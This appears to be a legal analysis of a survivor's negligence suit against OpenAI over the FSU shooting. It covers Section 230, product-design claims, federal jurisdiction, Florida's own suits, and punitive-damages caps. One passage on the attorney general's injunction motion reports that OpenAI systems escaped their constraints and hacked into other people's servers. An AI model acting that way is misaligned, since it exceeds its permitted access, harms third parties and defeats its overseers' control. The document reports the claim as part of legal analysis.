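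Joshi's *Complaint* (which cites Section 230 as Section 203) gives two reasons why the statute does not protect OpenAI. It makes a good argument that ChatGPT communicates actively with users rather than passively storing other people's information. Its second reason, that OpenAI created the information it uses to train the chatbot, is mostly wrong, because large language models learn largely from text that other people wrote. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* puts this point better, alleging that OpenAI is responsible for creating the outputs through its training, coding and safety rules.

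### Did someone else provide ChatGPT's answers?

OpenAI's best counter-argument is based on its public statement that ChatGPT gave facts available across the internet. On this view, other people provided the facts and ChatGPT only rearranged them for a user who asked. Courts have protected automated rearrangement before. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), search engines had turned false locations supplied by dishonest locksmiths into pins on a map. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered the pins because the underlying information still came from the locksmiths.

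Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes other decisions that favour neutral tools, including *Force v. Facebook* (2019), which protected the algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users. But it warns that a service may lose protection when it uses generative AI to produce something new. The article compares a platform to the owner of a water pipe, who is not responsible for the water unless he adds his own.

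Two rulings that a federal judge in California issued on the same day in March 2026 illustrate the distinction. Both suits concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks:

| Suit | What the plaintiffs said Meta did | Section 230 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Its AI tools wrote some of the text and made images for the advertisements | No protection at that stage |
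| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Its algorithms showed the advertisements to more people | Claim barred |

In *Bouck*, the judge accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the false statements without the fraudsters' input, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests the decision could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies word for word but not text it newly composes.

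Gourley's argument for authorship is stronger than the *Bouck* plaintiffs' because the fraudsters gave Meta's software a sales pitch to improve, while Ikner gave ChatGPT only questions. ChatGPT's prediction of how the country would react to a shooting at FSU cannot have existed on any website in that form. OpenAI has a better argument about the union's busy hours if ChatGPT took them from someone else's page, but OpenAI would have to show that. Section 230's main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, said in 2023 that they did not think the law covered generative AI. Their opinion doesn't bind a judge, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "in whole or in part".

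The *Bouck* judge also said something that could help Mall with her aiding-and-abetting claim. Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance. His reasoning supports treating OpenAI as knowing what its systems process. The blog fairly criticises him for not addressing the hard question of when a machine knows something.

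### Suing over the design

The plaintiffs' second argument would matter more if a judge decided that other people had provided ChatGPT's facts. Mall says she is suing OpenAI over its own conduct, including design, testing and a failure to restrict access, and not as a publisher. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), after three young men died in a speeding car. Their parents blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, and the court held that they were suing Snap as the maker of a product.

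*Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025) went further. A federal judge in Rhode Island let a man's design claim proceed against the company behind an anonymous police tip line that someone had used to send false reports about him. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) objects that Section 230 protects a decision to leave other people's content unedited as much as a decision to edit it. That objection is persuasive when the harm comes from what another person wrote, so calling a claim a design claim will not always get around Section 230.

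OpenAI could try the same reasoning against the claim that it failed to monitor Ikner, since he wrote the messages himself. But OpenAI did not publish those messages to anyone, and nobody was hurt by reading them. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that a modelling website had failed to warn a woman about rapists who were using it to find victims. Florida law makes it hard for Gourley to establish a duty to warn, and Section 230 adds little to that difficulty.

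On balance, Section 230 is a poor defence for OpenAI, and it may also be a risky one, because the company would have to argue that the answers came from other people while also claiming them as its own protected speech. Gourley has the reverse problem, since arguing that OpenAI wrote the answers makes them look more like OpenAI's speech. The *Bouck* plaintiffs faced a similar difficulty. They overcame Meta's Section 230 defence by arguing that Meta had helped write the advertisements, but in June 2026 the judge dismissed their suit because that argument had turned it into a securities claim that federal law did not allow.

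The survivor can contest both defences without outright contradiction, because Section 230 depends on who created the information. The First Amendment defence depends instead on whether the output is protected expression and, if so, whether the law can still impose liability for it. So OpenAI could have created an answer that the Constitution does not protect in these circumstances.

A Section 230 defence can help a defendant by delaying a case, even if the defence eventually fails. Such delays became harder to obtain on the west coast in August 2026, when a federal appeals court held that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. In Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230*, Masnick complains that this removes the law's main benefit, ending weak suits early. The decision does not bind courts in Florida, but if the judge in Tallahassee followed it, OpenAI would normally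 have to go through discovery and trial before it could appeal against a ruling that Section 230 did not apply.

Congress could settle part of the dispute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, Bloomberg Government reported. Such a law could help Gourley argue that ChatGPT is a product, if it covered the April 2025 shooting. It could not remove OpenAI's First Amendment defence, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

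## Where the case stands and what Gourley could recover

Gourley's suit was just over three months old at the start of December 2026, and no news outlet had reported a ruling on it. By then, OpenAI had moved to dismiss suits over the shooting at least three times. Law360 did not name the plaintiffs in its brief summaries of these motions, but court deadlines help identify the suits.

| Date of report, 2026 | Reporter | Step | Main argument, and the section that discusses it |
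|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Curley | OpenAI moves to dismiss one woman's suit | No knowledge of the plan and no duty to warn: "Did OpenAI owe a duty to people its user might attack?" |
| 14 October | Capriel | Joshi opposes OpenAI | The First Amendment: "Do free speech or Section 230 protect OpenAI?" |
| 21 October | Field | OpenAI moves to dismiss three suits | Criminal use of facts: "Did ChatGPT help cause the attack?" Not a product: "Is ChatGPT a product, and was GPT-4o defective?" |
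| 25 November | Mathur-Ashton | OpenAI moves to dismiss "a number of" amended suits | No basis in established law, mainly a question of duty |

The September motion was probably against Joshi's suit. The Tallahassee court's rules give a plaintiff 14 days to answer a motion to dismiss, and Capriel reported Joshi's answer 16 days after Curley reported the motion. The other known suits are Mall's, Askins's and Gourley's, and OpenAI moved against three suits in October. Gourley's is therefore probably one of them, unless Morales's family had sued by then.

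Gourley has probably amended her complaint as well. Federal rules let a plaintiff amend once without permission within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss, and the defendant then has 14 days to respond. Those periods add up to 35 days, which is the gap between Field's report and Mathur-Ashton's. An amended complaint replaces the original, so the judge may no longer be assessing the 71-page complaint that reporters described in August. Mathur-Ashton mentions victims' families as well as survivors, which suggests that Joshi has amended too.

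The plaintiffs' answers to the November motion would be due around 9 December. A ruling before the new year would be quick.

News coverage of Gourley's suit gives neither its case number nor its judge. The earlier suits, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (4:26-cv-00222), *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (4:26-cv-00334) and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (4:26-cv-00335), went to three different judges. The initials after those case numbers match Judges Mark Walker, Allen Winsor and Robert Hinkle. Mall and Askins filed on the same day but drew different judges, so the court did not join their suits at the outset. A judge may have joined some of the suits since, which would explain why Field treats three together, but OpenAI may simply have filed similar motions in each.

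If the suits stay separate, Gourley could lose on an argument that another judge rejects in Mall's case, because trial judges in the same district do not have to follow each other's rulings.

### A shareholder in Pittsburgh

Seven of the eleven OpenAI companies that Joshi sued are limited liability companies (LLCs). If Gourley sued the same eleven in federal court, the case could stay there only if none of the seven had a member who shares her citizenship. Checking this can mean tracing ownership through several levels, because when a member is itself an LLC or a partnership, the court looks at that entity's members too. One person from her state with a small stake in a venture capital fund among those members could, in principle, take the case out of federal court. A corporation, by contrast, is a citizen only of the state that chartered it and the state where it has its headquarters, whoever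 owns its shares.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 probably reduced this risk. Courts look at citizenship on the day of filing, and by August 2026 the main for-profit company was a corporation. If outside investors hold their shares in that corporation, and it owns the LLCs outright, the investors' citizenship does not count. Aestas Management Company, the shell company for share sales, should be checked more closely because some employees and shareholders may have become members.

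Gourley's citizenship also needs checking. WTXL calls her a Pennsylvania resident, but citizenship depends on where a person intends to live permanently. Students usually keep the citizenship of their home state. If she had decided to settle in Florida before she sued, her lawyers would have to look for Florida members instead.

OpenAI should already have disclosed its citizenship, including any it takes from its members, because Rule 7.1 of the federal rules has required each party in a diversity case to file a statement of this since December 2022. Gourley's lawyers should still check that statement, because the parties cannot agree to overlook a lack of jurisdiction, and a court must act on it even after a trial. In *Belleville Catering v. Champaign Market Place* (2003), a federal appeals court threw out a $220,000 jury award, partly because the lawyers had treated an LLC as a corporation.

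If a judge finds that one of the companies has a Pennsylvania member, the judge can usually drop that company and keep the rest in the case. Gourley could easily do without a company that only handled share sales, but if she lost the company that ran ChatGPT, she would probably have to start again in a Florida state court.

By then it might be too late. Since 2023 Florida has generally allowed only two years to sue for negligence, so her deadline is in April 2027, and the state has no general law that preserves a claim while it is in the wrong court. The limit for product claims is four years, but it applies only if ChatGPT counts as a product. She could protect herself by filing a second suit in state court before the deadline, or by getting OpenAI to agree in writing not to use the deadline as a defense.

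### Waiting for the criminal trial

Ikner's trial is now due to start on 8 June 2027. Prosecutors have already released Ikner's messages, so Gourley does not have to wait for the trial to read them. The trial would add testimony under oath. Police witnesses may explain what was on Ikner's phone and when he took the guns, which could help settle the dispute over causation.

The delay probably won't stop her suit. Judges sometimes pause a civil case during a related prosecution, usually to protect someone who is a defendant in both. Ikner is a defendant in Joshi's suit but apparently not in Gourley's.

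His own testimony may be unavailable for much longer. A death sentence in Florida leads to an automatic appeal, and he could keep refusing to answer questions until that appeal ended. The June date may also be pushed back, since his lawyers obtained the postponement partly by citing his mental health, and a court cannot try a defendant who is mentally unfit.

A conviction would do little for Gourley. OpenAI's defence does not depend on denying that Ikner was the gunman.

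### Florida against OpenAI

Attorney General Uthmeier had already opened a civil investigation into OpenAI when he announced a criminal one in April 2026, WYSU (2026) reported. In late September, FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* still described the criminal investigation as a probe into possible charges.

The criminal investigation could produce the records Gourley most needs, which are OpenAI's internal records on how it handled users who seemed dangerous. She may not see them for some time, though, because Florida's public-records law exempts material from an active criminal investigation. The investigation could also delay her lawsuit. OpenAI's employees, unlike the company itself, have a Fifth Amendment right to remain silent, and those who fear prosecution may refuse to testify in her case. OpenAI could ask the judge in her case to postpone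 discovery for that reason.

The state's civil suit, filed on 1 June 2026, is more promising as a source of evidence. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the FSU gunman, of encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves, and of addicting children. Uthmeier told reporters that OpenAI and Altman could owe billions of dollars in penalties. None of that money would compensate Gourley for her injuries.

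Uthmeier filed the state's suit in Highlands County, but OpenAI moved it to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). By 10 September a federal judge had sent it back. According to Mealey's, in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the state's consumer-protection claims did not become federal claims merely because they relied on a breach of federal law. OpenAI also could not use diversity jurisdiction, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

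On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. FOX 13 reported that it would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards, encouraging minors to use ChatGPT, or giving ChatGPT human attributes. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed the motion as undecided in mid-November.

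Much of that motion concerns events after the shooting. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the motion cites OpenAI systems that escaped their constraints and hacked into other people's servers. Gourley cannot use those incidents to prove what OpenAI knew in April 2025. But OpenAI's safety staff could have to testify at a hearing on the injunction before her own case reaches discovery. And if the state obtains documents about Ikner's account, her lawyers can ask for the same set, and OpenAI would find it hard to object that producing them costs too much.

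The attorney general's suit is unlikely to delay Gourley's. Legal Newsline reported that Judge Seeborg let the federal Soelberg suit continue because he doubted that the parallel state case would resolve it. Gourley has at least as strong an argument for proceeding, since the attorney general is not suing over her injuries.

### What her injuries are worth

To compensate Gourley for her losses, a jury would add up her medical bills, the future care she needs, the earnings she will lose, and a sum for pain and emotional harm. Florida puts no general cap on such awards in a case like hers. It limits many claims for emotional distress to people who suffered a physical impact, a requirement she should meet because she was shot.

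Gourley may recover less for past medical treatment than she was billed. A 2023 Florida law generally limits evidence of the cost of that treatment to the amount paid, and hospitals often accept far less from insurers than they bill. Some federal judges may not apply the law, because it can be read as a rule of evidence, and federal courts follow their own rules of evidence.

Gourley's age could increase her damages if her injuries are permanent, because lost earning capacity depends on the years of work ahead and a student has most of her career left. Reports describe the injuries as life-threatening but give no detail about lasting effects, so any estimate of her damages would be a guess.

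### When can a jury punish OpenAI?

Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The statute defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to the safety of those exposed to it. Gourley would have to prove either by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. She would also have to show that OpenAI itself was responsible, for instance because its managers knowingly approved an employee's reckless conduct.

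The rushed launch of GPT-4o could matter most here. If employees objected and managers overruled them, that suggests indifference, but it must be indifference to the relevant danger, and that week's tests were about catastrophic risks. The Las Vegas bombing of January 2025 is more relevant, but continuing to offer the product after one such case falls far short of conscious disregard. Gourley would need internal warnings that managers read and ignored.

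Section 768.73 of the Florida Statutes caps the award. With $5 million in compensation, an invented figure, the limits work out as follows:

| What the jury finds | Cap on punitive damages | With $5 million in compensation | Most she could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence or intentional misconduct | Three times compensation, or $500,000 if that is more | $15 million | $20 million |
| Also, the sole motive was unreasonable financial gain, and a policymaker knew of the danger and the high likelihood of injury | Four times compensation, or $2 million if that is more | $20 million | $25 million |
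| OpenAI specifically intended to harm Gourley, and did | None | No statutory limit | No statutory limit |

Gourley is unlikely to get beyond the threefold limit. Wanting to beat Google by a day is a commercial motive, but OpenAI can point to its safety work as evidence that money was not its only concern. A "high likelihood of injury" would be even harder to prove, because nearly all of ChatGPT's users never hurt anyone. The uncapped category requires an intent that none of the plaintiffs has plausibly alleged.

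An appeals court might reduce even $15 million. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that when compensation is substantial, the Constitution may allow punitive damages no larger than the compensation. If that limit applied, she would receive $10 million in total.

Another part of the statute could leave Gourley with no punitive damages. If any state or federal court has already awarded punitive damages against a defendant for the same course of conduct, a later plaintiff generally cannot collect them again. She can avoid this bar only by persuading the judge, with clear and convincing evidence, that the earlier award was totally insufficient, and the court must then subtract the earlier amount from hers. Joshi sued more than three months before her. NPR counted more than 20 suits against OpenAI in June, and OpenAI might argue that a punitive verdict in a suicide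 case over GPT-4o punished the same conduct. Gourley therefore has a reason to resist delay, apart from the risk that memories will fade.

Suing in federal court makes it easier for Gourley to plead punitive damages. Florida courts require a plaintiff to show some evidence for punitive damages before pleading them, but a federal appeals court held in *Cohen v. Office Depot* (1999) that this rule does not apply in federal cases.

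### Who pays for the gunman's share?

Under section 768.81, Florida usually makes each defendant in a negligence case pay only for its own percentage of fault, and negligence cases include product claims. If a jury could assign Ikner most of the blame, Gourley might win and still collect very little, because OpenAI would owe only its own share and Ikner probably has almost no money.

The section has an exception for actions "based upon an intentional tort", and the Florida Supreme Court read it broadly in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997). A man shot by an unknown attacker in the car park of a Wal-Mart in Jacksonville sued the store and the owner of the shopping centre for poor security. The defendants wanted the jury to assign part of the fault to the attacker, but the court refused. It held that a careless defendant may not reduce its liability by shifting it to a criminal whose act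 was the foreseeable result of the carelessness.

In 2023 the legislature reversed this rule for one group. When a visitor sues the owner or operator of property over a third party's crime, the jury must now consider the criminal's fault too. Wal-Mart would win on this point today, but the change does not cover OpenAI, because Gourley was not on its premises. The legislature left the exception in section 768.81 as it was, which suggests that *Merrill Crossings* still protects other plaintiffs. OpenAI can reply that the case was about security at a shop, that the legislature clearly no longer supports it, and that a judge should not extend it to a chatbot. The statute's wording favors Gourley, though no Florida appellate decision appears to have applied the rule to a software company.

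Her position also has some logic. To establish proximate cause, she must prove that a shooting was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's carelessness, and that same proof would show why the company should not be able to shift the damages to the gunman.

Dividing the fault between OpenAI and Ikner could greatly reduce what Gourley recovers. Suppose the jury values her injuries at $5 million and puts 80 per cent of the fault on Ikner. Under *Merrill Crossings*, OpenAI owes the full $5 million and can try to recover some of it from him. If the fault is divided, OpenAI owes $1 million. The court might then apply the threefold cap to that smaller sum, which would limit punitive damages to $3 million and reduce the most she could receive from $20 million to $4 million. The choice between the threefold and fourfold caps makes far less difference.

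### What happens after the ruling

If the judge dismisses the whole suit, Gourley may ask to amend her complaint again, but she will need permission if she has already used the one amendment she can make without it. Her lawyers should ask before the judge rules, because a judge in this part of the country does not have to offer a plaintiff with a lawyer another chance that she did not request. If she does not amend, she can appeal, which would probably take a year or more, and longer if the appeals court consulted the Florida Supreme Court.

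Gourley can recover for her injuries only once, however many claims she wins, so if the court dismissed her other claims, a single claim for careless design could still bring the same compensation as six. But she would lose leverage in discovery. If she had no claim about monitoring, OpenAI would resist handing over records of how its reviewers worked, which may be her best evidence of gross negligence. She usually could not appeal the dismissal until the rest of the case was over.

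If its motion fails, OpenAI normally has 14 days to file an answer admitting or denying each allegation. If it wants the jury to assign fault to Ikner, it would also have to plead that he was to blame. Discovery would follow. OpenAI could then ask for judgment without a trial by arguing that no reasonable jury could find that ChatGPT made a difference. Gourley would need to respond with evidence, not just allegations.

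Many suits that get this far settle. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled about eight months after Judge Conway let most of it proceed. A settlement would spare Gourley the arguments over causation and divided fault, either of which could leave her with almost nothing, and spare OpenAI a public trial about its safety testing. It might also keep the company's records out of public view, which matters more to the other plaintiffs than to her.
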